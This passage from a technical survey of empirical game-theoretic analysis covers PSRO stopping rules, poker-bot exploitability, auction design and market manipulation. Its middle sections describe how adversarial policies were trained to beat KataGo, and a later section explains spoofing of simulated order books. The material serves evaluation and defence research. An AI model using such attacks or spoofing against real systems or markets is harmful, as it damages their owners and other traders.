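Some games designed for research had a different shape. In Colonel Blotto, two players each divide ten units among five fields, and whoever has more units on a field wins it. The clusters kept growing with strength, because a player who always favours the same fields is easy to beat, so strong play requires mixing over many arrangements. A small version of poker showed a similar pattern. Players in Blotto and in sealed-bid auctions choose without seeing the others' choices, so the results for chess-like games may be a poor guide to auctions. The measurements also apply only to symmetric two-player zero-sum games, which excludes most auctions and markets.

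Czarnecki and colleagues also tested how many opponents a learner has to remember. They started with a small group of the weakest strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest strategy that beat the group on average. Small groups cycled, but almost all groups above a certain size, which differed between games, reached the strongest strategies. One opponent was enough in a perfectly ordered game, while no group size was enough in the disc game. Double oracle and PSRO normally keep every strategy, so they avoid the cycling that comes from forgetting, but their payoff table grows each round.

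### How much the shape depends on the sample

Noughts and crosses has more than $10^{567}$ pure strategies, so the spinning top may describe only the sampled programs and not the whole game. The narrow lower end appears partly because Czarnecki and colleagues included programs that try to lose. The StarCraft players came from a process that trained later versions to beat earlier ones, which made the earliest versions look as if they were trying to lose. Czarnecki and colleagues say their StarCraft results describe the players AlphaStar produced and not necessarily StarCraft II itself.

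Czarnecki and colleagues also show that random numbers can produce the same shape. They gave each of 1,000 imaginary strategies a random strength and added a random amount to the payoff of every pairing. Most strengths were close to the average, so mid-strength strategies had more close rivals to form cycles with. They offer this as a simple model of a game of skill, but it also means that a bulge in the middle can arise just because more strategies are there, and not because of anything in the game's rules.

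One of their tests does not depend on sampled programs. For noughts and crosses, they calculated how long a cycle the signalling argument guarantees when players must search a given number of moves ahead. This lower bound fell rapidly as the search deepened, which supports the claim that cycling shrinks as play improves, at least for the bound in one very small game.

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, tested the idea on more than a billion human games from two online chess servers, Lichess and FICS. They used players' ratings to measure strength and again found the most cycling in the middle. It peaked where players were most common, at ratings of about 1300 to 1700 on Lichess. They conclude that cycling makes it hard for players at this level to improve. That overlap is weak evidence for their conclusion, since the random model also has the most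 cycling where strategies are most common. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar shape in more than 10,000 human games of xiangqi (Chinese chess).

These results make it plausible that strong strategies for chess-like games need fewer additions than weak ones, but they don't establish how many rounds an analyst must run before it is safe to stop. Czarnecki and colleagues note that there is no simple way to find the size of the widest layer without going through the entire game.

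### When to stop

Many PSRO studies stop after a fixed number of rounds. This makes the amount of computation predictable and lets researchers compare methods on equal terms, but the number isn't based on any property of the game. Regret can rise from one round to the next, so testing a range of late rounds, as in the 2026 study of strategies learned without access to the true game, is safer than testing only the final one.

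Another common rule is to stop once the estimated regret falls below a threshold. This guarantees an approximate equilibrium of the base game if the best responses are exact, but with learned responses it may only mean that training has become less effective. A sensible precaution is to run several more rounds with new random starting points and a different learning algorithm or training target. *A-PSRO* (2023), a paper on training in zero-sum games, notes that methods which improve a strategy in small steps often stall among cycles, so one such method's repeated failure to find a better response is weak evidence that none exists.

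Regret that stays the same for many rounds is a poor reason to stop. It stays at 1 before falling to 0 in rock-paper-scissors, the traveller's dilemma and the game with 1,000 strategies, but it stays at 1 forever in the game where the larger number wins. The analyst can learn more by playing each new strategy against all the old ones. If it loses to some of them, there is a cycle, and keeping the old strategies matters. If it beats them all by margins that shrink towards zero, the loop may be close enough to an equilibrium to stop. If the margins do not shrink, the analyst should ask whether the base game has an equilibrium, or whether adding a missing limit to the simulator, such as a bidder's budget, would give it one.

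## Strong game-playing programs beaten by targeted opponents

A program that beats every opponent it has met may still lose heavily to one built to defeat it. Its record covers only a limited set of opponents, just as an equilibrium over a restricted strategy set accounts only for the strategies in that set. Researchers have measured this weakness in poker and Go, in some cases for programs far stronger than any human player.

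Suppose a program wins 1 from each of 99 known opponents but would lose 1 to a hundredth that nobody has tried. Adding the missing opponent lowers the program's average payoff only from 1 to 0.98, but its worst result falls from 1 to −1. For a strategy $\sigma$, the two measures are

$$\text{average} = \sum_t w(t)\,u(\sigma, t), \qquad \text{worst case} = \min_t u(\sigma, t)$$

where $w(t)$ is the weight that the tester gives to opponent $t$. The average depends on which opponents the tester includes, while the minimum covers every strategy in the base game. In a zero-sum game where the players take turns in each seat, the exploitability of a single program is the amount it loses per game, on average, to a best-responding opponent.

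### Exact best responses in limit poker

In two-player limit Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards, up to five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting, and the rules fix the size of each bet. The game has about $9 \times 10^{17}$ states, so checking them all at three billion a second would take roughly ten years. Programmers therefore solved a smaller game that groups similar hands and treats each group as one hand. This is a restricted game, because both players can use only strategies that play every hand in a group the same way.

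Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, found a way to calculate how much such a solution loses in the full game:

1. Go through the public situations, each consisting of the shared cards and the betting so far.
2. In each one, calculate how likely the program is to have arrived there with each of its possible hands, of which there are up to 1,326. The opponent cannot see the program's cards, and the program cannot see the opponent's, so one set of calculations serves for all the opponent's hands.
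3. When the betting ends, sort the hands by strength. Running totals then give the opponent's chance of winning with each hand, without comparing every pair of hands.
4. Work backwards, choosing the most profitable action for each of the opponent's hands.

The calculation also treats suits as interchangeable when the difference between them cannot matter. It takes 76 days on one processor, or a little over a day on 72 processors.

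Johanson and colleagues applied it to programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The table gives results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand. A player who always folds loses 1,000 in one seat and 500 in the other, or 750 on average.

| Program | Result against Rockhopper, the top-ranked program | Loss to a best response |
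|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (first version) | −3 | 135 |
| Hyperborean (second version) | −1 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | | 300 |
| GS6 | −37 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |
| Always folding | | 750 |

A program's results against Rockhopper were a poor guide to its exploitability. PULPO and the first version of Hyperborean did almost equally well against Rockhopper, but a best response would win about three times as much from PULPO as from that version of Hyperborean. Rockhopper itself could lose more than twice as much to a best response as either version of Hyperborean. For comparison, professional poker players use a rule of thumb that a strong player should aim to win at least 50 milli-big-blinds per hand.

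PULPO was highly exploitable, but it won a separate event that rewarded total winnings against all the entrants. Unlike the other programs, it was not designed to approximate an equilibrium. Its design traded some protection against strong opponents for larger winnings from weak ones, which is sensible in a tournament where the kind of opponents is known in advance.

Solving the smaller game more accurately could make a program worse. As the solving algorithm ran, exploitability in the full game first fell quickly and then slowly rose, even though it kept falling in the smaller game. Johanson and colleagues call this a form of overfitting. It resembles the Leduc poker result in which stopping short of the restricted equilibrium lowered full-game regret. Exploitability fell steadily as finer groupings of the cards increased the size of the smaller game, although earlier research on toy poker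 games had found cases where a finer grouping greatly increased exploitability.

High exploitability was avoidable. By 2015 a program called Cepheus had essentially solved the full game of heads-up limit Texas hold'em, using more than 900 processor-years of computation and 11 terabytes of storage.

### A lower bound for no-limit poker

No-limit hold'em lets players bet any number of their remaining chips, which raises the number of decision points from about $10^{14}$ in limit hold'em to more than $10^{160}$. Computing an exact best response was infeasible, so Lisý and Bowling (2016) devised a much simpler opponent, *local best response*, in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*.

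The method tracks how likely the program is to hold each possible hand. Suppose two hands are equally likely, and the program raises 80 per cent of the time with one and 20 per cent with the other. After a raise, the first hand has a probability of 0.8. The method then chooses its own action by assuming that the program either folds immediately or that both players only check or call from then on. If the pot is $P$ and there is nothing to call, a bet of $b$ is worth

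$$fP + (1-f)\left[w(P+b) - (1-w)b\right]$$

where $f$ is the chance that the program folds and $w$ is the chance of winning if it does not. With a pot of 10, a bet of 10, a 40 per cent chance of a fold and an even chance of winning otherwise, the bet is worth 7. If the chance of winning without the bet is also even, checking is worth 5, so the method bets.

The method misses many chances to exploit the program because it looks only one action ahead. But it plays legal poker, so its average winnings against the program are still a valid lower bound on exploitability.

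Lisý and Bowling tested two Hyperborean programs from earlier competitions, along with Slumbot and Act1, which placed second and third in 2016. The table shows how much each program lost, in thousandths of a big blind per hand, under different limits on the opponent's betting.

| Bets available to the opponent | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fold or call only) | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 |
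| Pot-sized or all chips, last two rounds | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 |
| 56 sizes, all four rounds | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 |
| 56 sizes, last two rounds | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |

Every program could lose more than four times as much as a player who always folded. In matches among the top three programs of 2016, the margins were all below 24. Act1 lost the least to local best response, but Slumbot had beaten it in the competition.

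The third row of the table shows how much a lower bound depends on the search. Allowing bets in all four rounds gave the opponent more options but usually reduced its winnings, because the opponent bet heavily before learning much about the program's hand. An analyst who tried only that version would have concluded that the 2014 Hyperborean program was safer than always folding.

Most of the losses came from grouping hands, not from unfamiliar bet sizes. The Hyperborean programs still lost more than 4,700 when the opponent used only bets included in the programs' own smaller games.

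Another program distinguished every hand but was designed for only pot-sized and all-in bets. Limited to those bets, local best response lost 536 against it, although an exact best response with the same limit would have won 90. When local best response could use 56 bet sizes, it won 2,403. The program had come close to solving its restricted game but was highly exploitable when an opponent used bets its designers had left out.

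These figures describe programs from 2013 to 2016. Brown and Sandholm reported in 2018 that a newer program, Libratus, had beaten top professionals at no-limit hold'em. But a match against professionals is also a test against particular opponents, so it doesn't measure exploitability.

### Learning the best response

Local best response relies on features of poker, such as the small number of possible private hands. *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), by Finbarr Timbers and colleagues, instead uses reinforcement learning and look-ahead search. The learner trains against the fixed program and uses that program's action probabilities to estimate its hidden information. In games where Timbers and colleagues could calculate exact exploitability, the learned responses gave estimates close to it.

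They also trained an opponent for a copy of AlphaZero, a system that learned to play Go and other board games by playing against itself. The opponent won 90 per cent of Go games when AlphaZero played without searching ahead, and 65 per cent when it used 800 *visits* per move, a measure of how much it searches. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimates that AlphaZero with 800 visits plays at least as well as one of the world's top 200 professionals.

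### The attack on KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained their own attackers against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo also learns by self-play, and with 4,096 visits per move it is much stronger than the best human players. In Go, players take turns placing stones and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them.

The attacker could run KataGo's neural network on any position but had no access to its weights. It trained by playing against KataGo, whose network stayed fixed. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies. An untrained attacker would have lost every game against KataGo at full strength, so training started against an early version, then moved on to later versions and let KataGo search more deeply as the attacker's win rate rose.

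The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Training it took 0.13 per cent as much computation as training KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo did not search. It lost all 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that passed only when a pass could no longer change the result.

Training a second attacker against the patched program took about 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo. This attacker exploits a different weakness by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often doesn't drop until one move before the capture.

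This attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the original KataGo with 4,096 visits. With ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

The attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats people, yet amateurs beat the attacker. This is a cycle involving one of the strongest Go programs in the world. Czarnecki and colleagues had argued that cycles become rarer as play improves, but nobody had trained the Go programs in their sample to defeat a particular opponent. Such a cycle may not appear in a sample of generally capable players.

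Years of ordinary use can also fail to reveal a weakness. Professionals and enthusiasts had practised with KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting either weakness. Self-play may have missed the second one because both sides made the same misjudgement, so neither side's evaluation favoured steering the game towards a ring.

### Other programs and human players

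The ring attacker also won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, although it had not trained against either program. These rates are low, but the attacker was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves.

People adapted the attack more successfully. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, enough of an advantage for a professional to beat almost anyone. Other players have used ring attacks against several more programs, including Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt.

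### Tests of defended programs

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the defended version, and it then won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, using a variation of the same attack.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024) tested this defence at later stages of training, along with two others. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a *vision transformer*. A convolutional network builds up information about the board from neighbouring points, while a vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. They then trained new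 attackers against each defended program.

| Defence | New attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, to December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| More positions in training, to May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, against the final attacker | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
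| Nine rounds, against a separately trained attacker | Ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, against the same separate attacker | Ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones. The rules forbid KataGo's natural reply because it would repeat an earlier position, and the attacker uses this restriction to revive a group that had seemed lost. Training this attacker took 6 per cent as much computation as training KataGo.

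The nine-round procedure resembles double oracle, since each round adds an opponent trained to beat the latest program. The final program lost only a few per cent of games to the attackers it had trained against, so the defence would have appeared to work if tested only against them. The separate attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the program, exposed the remaining weakness. But it won only 4 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, so the defence made an attack trained with little computation much less effective against deeper search.

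Nine rounds may also have been too few. The attackers took 18 times as much computation to train as the defences did, and all nine used some form of ring. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but the program had to learn each one separately. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, and they suggest that a larger and more varied collection of attacks might eventually protect a program fully. They also suggest trying methods such as PSRO, which keep a population of opponents.

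Changing the network to a vision transformer did not remove the weakness. The transformer learned only from its own games, but at 512 visits it lost 2.5 per cent of games even to the original attacker, which had never trained against it. Because very different networks share the weakness, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play training a likely cause.

### More recent results

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. On 24 recorded games by the original ring attacker, this reduced what they call the attack probability from 70 to 24 per cent. The mixed network also played better overall than a purely convolutional one. But because the games were recorded, the attacker could not adapt to the new network, and KataGo's first defence had also looked strong until researchers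 retrained the attacker.

Training a new attacker for every program takes a lot of computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a faster method, MADRID, which searches for game settings in which a program plays badly, without training an opponent. It can be used with many kinds of program. A weakness it finds counts towards exploitability only if an opponent can bring about the setting in which it appears during play.

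The KataGo results are also out of date. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and KataGo released new networks in March and April 2026. Greater strength alone is weak evidence that the new networks are safe, because the attacked versions were already far stronger than people. Measuring how exploitable the new networks are requires training attackers against them.

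### Access to the opponent

One objection is that real opponents rarely have this much access. Computing an exact best response requires the program's complete strategy, and local best response requires knowing how the program would act with hands it does not hold. Johanson and colleagues think it unlikely that an opponent without the full strategy could win as much as their calculations show. The KataGo attackers needed an unchanging opponent, repeated use of its network and a great deal of computation. The second attacker used the equivalent of one graphics processor running for about 2,200 days.

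This objection is stronger for private programs that change often. Tseng and colleagues suggest a defence that updates the program while an attacker is still learning, so the attacker would have no fixed version to train against. But KataGo is open source, so anyone could practise against a copy. Access matters more for discovering a weakness than for using it, because once the attack existed, people could use it on programs they had no special access to.

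### Attackers that lose to ordinary players

A strategy that beats one program may also seem unimportant if it loses to most other players. Suppose a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, and the ring attacker wins 97 per cent of its games against KataGo but loses every game against anyone else. Its average score is positive only if KataGo accounts for more than about 52 per cent of its games. It would be a poor choice against a mixed field of unknown opponents.

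The calculation changes when a player can recognise the opponent. The Go expert could use the ring attack against KataGo and play normally against everyone else, so the trained attacker's losses to amateurs are not a weakness of every player who uses the attack. In an equilibrium analysis, the objection fails regardless. If the other player uses KataGo's strategy in the profile, a deviation only has to do well against that strategy.

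### Bidding programs in repeated auctions

Auctions come closest to these tests when a bidder uses the same program, with the same settings, many times. A rival who can buy the software or build a good imitation from past bids can practise against it in private. Repetition also spreads the cost of finding a best response over many auctions. In the two-bidder first-price auction, a bidder gains 0.019 per auction by switching to the best response against a rival who bids 0.7 of their value. If finding that response costs 100 times the item's highest possible value, the gains cover the cost after about 5,300 auctions.

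A government spectrum auction held every few years is much less similar to these games. Rivals have few chances to practise, bidders may change their plans between sales, and people may overrule their software. Even in frequent auctions, a copy of a bidding program may not reveal the private values or budget its owner entered.

Auctions also differ from poker and Go because one bidder's loss need not be another's gain. In the two-bidder auction, a rival could reduce a program's profit to zero by always bidding 1, but would lose 0.5 per auction on average. An attacker trained only to hurt the program might learn this useless strategy.

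In a coin-collecting game in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), an attacker rewarded for lowering the program's score collected no coins. This reduced every program's score to zero, so it revealed no weakness specific to any of them. The paper instead requires the attacker to use a strategy that would be sensible with some other partner. A program that scored 240 with a copy of itself scored only 4.6 with this attacker, partly because it played as if the two players would move around each other clockwise.

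A test of a bidding program should therefore reward the attacker for its own profit, as in the regret formula. It should also include the other bidders, since a bid low enough to exploit the program may lose to a third bidder.

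## Testing whether conclusions about the rules survive new strategies

Analysts often simulate an auction to compare sets of rules, for example to learn whether rule A yields more welfare than rule B. Such a conclusion can survive a profitable deviation if the new strategy changes welfare by about the same amount under both rules. But in the two-bidder auction, adding one bid fraction to the list removes a 40 per cent difference in revenue between the two formats. To test whether a conclusion holds, the analyst has to add strategies and compare the rules again.

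### A test in rounds

1. Write the conclusion as an inequality, such as $W_A > W_B$, where $W$ is the participants' total payoff, the seller's revenue or whatever else the conclusion concerns. Decide in advance how large a difference would matter.
2. Solve the restricted game under each rule and record the difference.
3. Search for profitable deviations from the equilibria under both rules, with equal effort.
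4. Add each strategy found to both lists, if both rules permit it. Simulate the missing profiles, solve both games again and record the new difference.
5. Search for strategies that would reverse the inequality, even if they are not the most profitable ones, and add those too.
6. Repeat for a number of rounds fixed in advance, and longer if the difference is still changing.

If a game has several equilibria, the analyst can record both ends of the range:

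$$D^{\min} = \min W_A - \max W_B, \qquad D^{\max} = \max W_A - \min W_B$$

The minimum and maximum are taken over the equilibria found under each rule. If $D^{\min}$ is positive, rule A is better whichever of these equilibria the participants reach. If the minimum and maximum have opposite signs, which rule is better depends on which equilibria they reach.

Searching equally hard under two rules means having an equal chance of finding a profitable deviation under each, which may take more computation for one rule than the other. Suppose a search finds 90 per cent of planted deviations under rule A but only 50 per cent under rule B, perhaps because rule B's auctions last longer. Rule B's equilibrium is then more likely to survive because the search is weaker. The analyst should search longer under rule B until the detection rates are similar.

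d'Eon, Newman and Leyton-Brown (2024), in *Understanding Iterative Combinatorial Auction Designs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, suggest a way to check a list of simple bidding rules. The analyst lets each bidder depart from the list up to $k$ times per auction. If one or two departures raise a bidder's profit a lot, the list is missing something important.

### Strategies that would reverse the conclusion

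The most profitable deviation need not be the one that affects whether the inequality holds. Suppose two players earn a total of 90 under rule B. Under rule A, each player's payoffs are as follows, with the player's own strategy in the rows and the other player's in the columns.

| Own strategy | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 45 | 35 |
| 2 | 55 | 49 | 38 |
| 3 | 51 | 48 | 40 |

With only strategy 1 on the list, the players earn a total of 100, so rule A is better by 10. The most profitable deviation is strategy 2, which gains 5. Once strategy 2 is on the list, both players use it and earn a total of 98. Strategy 3 gains nothing against this equilibrium, so the full-game regret is zero and the search stops, with rule A still better by 8.

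But both players using strategy 3 is also an equilibrium, and their total is then only 80, which makes rule A worse than rule B by 10. Strategy 3 gains only 1 against strategy 1, but an analyst who had added it first would have stopped at this equilibrium and preferred rule B.

Step 5 therefore needs a search that scores candidates by their effect on $D^{\min}$. A candidate should count only if players use it in some equilibrium of the larger game, because almost any rule gives a bad result when participants act against their own interests. Solving a new game for every candidate takes a lot of simulation. The analyst can start with less by simulating only the profile in which everyone uses the candidate, keeping the candidates that bring rule A's welfare below rule B's, and checking whether any listed strategy is a profitable deviation from that profile. Strategy 3 passes both checks. The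 analyst should also look for strategies that raise welfare under rule B, since these can reverse the inequality too.

### Reporting the outcome

If the ranking stays the same, the report should give the number of rounds, the smallest difference in any round and the largest deviation gain in the last round. It should also state whether players used the new strategies in equilibrium, because adding five strategies that nobody uses is a much weaker test than adding five that each led to a new equilibrium.

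If the difference between the rules keeps the same sign but changes in size, the analyst can still claim that rule A is better, but not by how much. A difference that falls from 10 to 6 to 3 is a reason to keep searching. Reporting the range over all rounds is safer than reporting only the last value, and including the sampling error for each round lets readers tell a real change from noise.

If the difference between the rules changes sign, the original conclusion holds only for participants who lack the new strategies. The report should name the strategy that caused the change and describe how hard it was to find, because participants may find it too. It should not just state the opposite ranking, because another round of search might also reverse that.

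### Spoofing in a simulated financial market

*Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) compares simulated markets with and without a spoofer, a trader who places misleading orders. In effect, this compares a market that permits spoofing with one that prevents it completely.

The other traders buy and sell one security in a continuous double auction and choose among eleven strategies. Seven are versions of zero intelligence, which makes random offers. The other four are versions of *heuristic belief learning*, a later form of Gjerstad-Dickhaut that learns from the order book (the public list of outstanding orders).

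The spoofer keeps an order to buy 200 units just below the highest genuine bid, in a book that otherwise averages 12 or 30 units per side. Learning traders take the order as a sign of demand and raise their offers. The model assumes the spoofer can replace its order instantly whenever the highest bid changes, so the order never trades.

Wang and colleagues used three levels of volatility in the security's value, three levels of noise in traders' observations of it, and either 28 or 65 traders. They studied each combination with and without a spoofer, which makes 36 games.

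They first added a spoofer while keeping the traders' strategies fixed at the equilibria without one. This raised prices in every environment with learning traders, and by more with 28 traders than with 65. With 28 traders, the learning traders together lost an average of 184, while the zero-intelligence traders gained 19. With 65, the learning traders lost 238 and the zero-intelligence traders gained 40. The net losses are about 0.9 and 0.5 per cent of the traders' total *surplus*, or gains from trade.

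Wang and colleagues then solved the games again with the spoofer present. Learning generally became less common but remained in most environments. For each of the 18 combinations of environment and market size, the table compares every equilibrium they found with the spoofer to every one they found without it.

| Traders' surplus with a spoofer | 28 traders | 65 traders |
|---|---|---|
| Lower in every comparison | 5 | 7 |
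| Lower in some comparisons and higher in others | 3 | 0 |
| The same | 1 | 0 |
| Higher in every comparison | 0 | 2 |

Spoofing lowers welfare in twelve of the 18 cases whichever equilibrium the traders reach. The two reversals are within sampling error. Both occur where traders' own observations are very noisy, and Wang and colleagues suggest that spoofing there may push learning traders towards zero-intelligence strategies that earn more.

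In the mixed cases, surplus depends more on which equilibrium is played than on whether there is a spoofer. With 28 traders and medium levels of volatility and noise, surplus without a spoofer is 17,927 in one equilibrium and 16,726 in another. With a spoofer, the highest equilibrium surplus is 17,883, which is 44 below the higher of those two.

Letting traders respond also changed the size of the effect. With 65 traders, high volatility and little noise, surplus fell from 42,455 to 41,815 (1.5 per cent) in one equilibrium and to 39,502 (7.0 per cent) in another. Nobody uses the learning strategies in the equilibrium with the larger loss, so the spoofer misleads no one. Surplus is low there because traders have stopped using the information in the order book.

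A search that ranked deviations only by profit might have overlooked spoofing. In a separate test with 28 traders, a trader who bought one unit cheaply and sold it later made an average profit of 201.8, which rose to 206.1 if it also spoofed while waiting to sell. The gain would presumably be larger for a spoofer with more units to sell, but even when it is small, everyone else can lose much more than the spoofer gains.

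The comparison may exaggerate the harm from spoofing, because none of the eleven strategies used on both sides was designed to resist it. However, the spoofer followed one simple fixed rule, and a cleverer one might do more damage. Wang and colleagues later developed two variants of the learning strategy. One ignores orders at a chosen price level where spoof orders are likely to be, and the other shifts its offers by a random amount. The second generally outperformed the original even without manipulation, so a repeat of the 36 games should include it on both sides.

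### Hiding part of the order book

Wang and colleagues also tested *cloaking*, a rule change in which the exchange hides the best few price levels on each side of the order book. This makes spoofing less effective but gives honest traders less information. In a volatile market without spoofing, hiding four levels reduced equilibrium surplus by about 5 per cent. Wang and colleagues conclude that cloaking can do more good than harm in moderately volatile markets.

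Wang and colleagues then looked for a strategy that would defeat the new rule. Their improved spoofer probes the market with small buy orders to discover the hidden prices before placing its large order. It could sometimes earn more than the spoofer in the earlier analysis, but only by making several attempts in each time step. They argue that so many orders may be impractical and would make the spoofer easier to detect. Their conclusion therefore depends partly on a judgement about speed and enforcement that a fast trading firm might not share.

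Later simulations support the direction of the main result but show its limits. In *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023), spoofing harmed traders who study the order book, and the harm grew with the size of the spoof orders, up to a certain size. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested two new spoofing strategies and found that spoofing was less harmful to others and much less profitable in highly liquid markets.

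### Storage costs in the supply-chain game

To stop the heavy first-day buying of components seen in the 2003 supply-chain tournament, the organisers introduced storage costs for 2004 and raised them fivefold after the qualifying round. First-day orders still rose by 14 per cent over 2003 in games without blocking. Vorobeychik, Kiekintveld and Wellman (2006), in *Empirical mechanism design*, concluded that no reasonable storage cost would probably have stopped the heavy buying.

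In *An Analysis of the 2004 Supply Chain Management Trading Agent Competition*, the same researchers had each of six players use the Deep Maize program and choose only a multiplier for its usual first-day order, from 0 to 1.5 in steps of 0.3. The target was for the six multipliers to add up to less than 2. A total of 3 would commit about a third of the suppliers' capacity for the whole game. The negative answer means that the total stays above 2 at every reasonable storage cost. The researchers judged each cost by the highest total among its equilibria, so a cost failed if even one equilibrium missed the target.

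Kiekintveld and colleagues tested annual storage costs of 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 per cent. The 2,670 simulated games took six months and covered only about a tenth of the possible profiles. They treated a profile as stable if no deviation they had simulated gained more than $2.5 million, so some of these profiles may be unstable even if players are limited to the listed strategies.

First-day buying fell as storage costs rose, but not by enough. At the costs used in the final round, the estimated totals ranged from about 3 to 4.5. Extending a straight line through the upper estimates suggested that the total would fall below 2 at a cost of 320 per cent. When the researchers simulated that cost, the total was still between 2.7 and 3.3, and the manufacturers almost always lost money.

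Several omitted strategies could change this answer. Even a player with a multiplier of 0 kept Deep Maize's other buying rules. A program designed to buy later might do better with a small first-day order, and storage costs might then matter more. FreeAgent, which won in 2004, bought 95 per cent of its non-processor components through requests made on the third day or later. It paid more for them than any other finalist but still made the highest profit.

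FreeAgent also blocked rivals' first-day requests for those components. If the list of strategies included blocking, first-day purchases might fall below the target at a moderate storage cost. However, three of the other finalists responded by placing large orders on the second day, which left them in much the same position as if their first-day orders had succeeded. Blocking could therefore reverse the inequality without solving the problem the organisers cared about. A better test would use an inequality about all purchases made before programs have learned much about demand.

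Including other omitted strategies might strengthen the negative answer. Programs could still order on the first day but ask for later delivery, which would reduce their storage costs. The analysis kept Deep Maize's delivery schedule fixed, so players could not adjust it as storage costs rose.

### Learned bidding in spectrum auctions

d'Eon and colleagues compared two rules for *clock auctions*, which governments use to sell radio spectrum. In each round, bidders state how many licences of each type they want at the current prices. Prices rise for any type with too much demand, and the auction ends when there is none. The auctioneer refuses reductions in demand that would leave licences unsold, so when several bidders reduce their demand at once, it needs a rule for deciding which reductions to accept.

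One rule puts the bidders in random order and processes each bidder's whole request in turn, while the other puts the individual licences in random order. Suppose two bidders both try to give up two small licences in exchange for one large licence. One of them can make the switch under the first rule. Under the second, each usually gives up only one small licence, which is not enough to be allowed to bid for the large one.

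d'Eon and colleagues trained bidders with two reinforcement-learning algorithms on 25 sets of bidder values, under both rules and from ten random starting points, for a total of 1,000 runs. They then rounded each trained policy to its most likely action in every situation. This made the strategies pure, so an exhaustive search could calculate each bidder's exact best response. In 904 runs the summed regret was zero. The researchers discarded 24 runs with a summed regret above 0.1. This check covers every strategy in the modelled auction.

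They also simulated *straightforward bidders*, who always ask for the most profitable bundle at current prices and ignore what may happen later. The table shows which rule gave the higher revenue and welfare.

| Bidders | Higher revenue | Higher welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Two, straightforward | By bidder | By bidder |
| Two, trained | By licence, in some equilibria | By bidder, in some equilibria |
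| Three, trained | By bidder | By bidder |

With two bidders, replacing straightforward bidding with trained strategies reversed the revenue ranking but not the welfare ranking. Straightforward bidders often left a licence unsold under the rule by licence, which lowered revenue. Trained bidders avoided trying to switch at the same time, so the auction could last longer and prices could rise further. In the games behind this comparison, the straightforward profiles had summed regret between 0.18 and 3.10, so they were not equilibria.

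The reversal appeared only when each bidder had at least three possible sets of values. When each had only one, so that both bidders knew each other's values, the differences between the rules disappeared. d'Eon and colleagues add that they would have reached very different conclusions if they had sampled only one equilibrium per game.

The revenue ranking reversed again with three bidders, this time because the researchers had changed the base game. They added a bidder and a small licence and raised the price increase per round from 5 to 20 per cent. The result therefore does not contradict the two-bidder finding, but it is a reason not to apply that finding to larger auctions. The evidence is also weaker, because the researchers could calculate exact regret for only 46 of the more reliable algorithm's 100 runs within an hour each. All 46 were close to equilibrium, but the comparison of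 the rules also included the 54 unchecked runs.

Even a restriction intended only to save computation can change the equilibria. When d'Eon and colleagues tried limiting the auction's length and penalised all bidders for reaching the limit, weak bidders could force stronger ones to give up a licence by threatening to keep bidding until then. The researchers therefore advise against such a limit and suggest forbidding bids that are always worse than dropping out.

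### Exploration and the welfare that analysts find

An analyst can also steer the search towards particular equilibria. Nguyen, Gu and Wellman (2025) did this with a version of PSRO in *Explicit Exploration for High-Welfare Equilibria in Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. In each round, their method builds a policy that imitates behaviour with high total payoffs. It then trains a response to the current solution while keeping that response similar to the imitating policy. In a bargaining game and a social dilemma, the method tended to find equilibria with higher welfare than standard PSRO did, without extra simulation.

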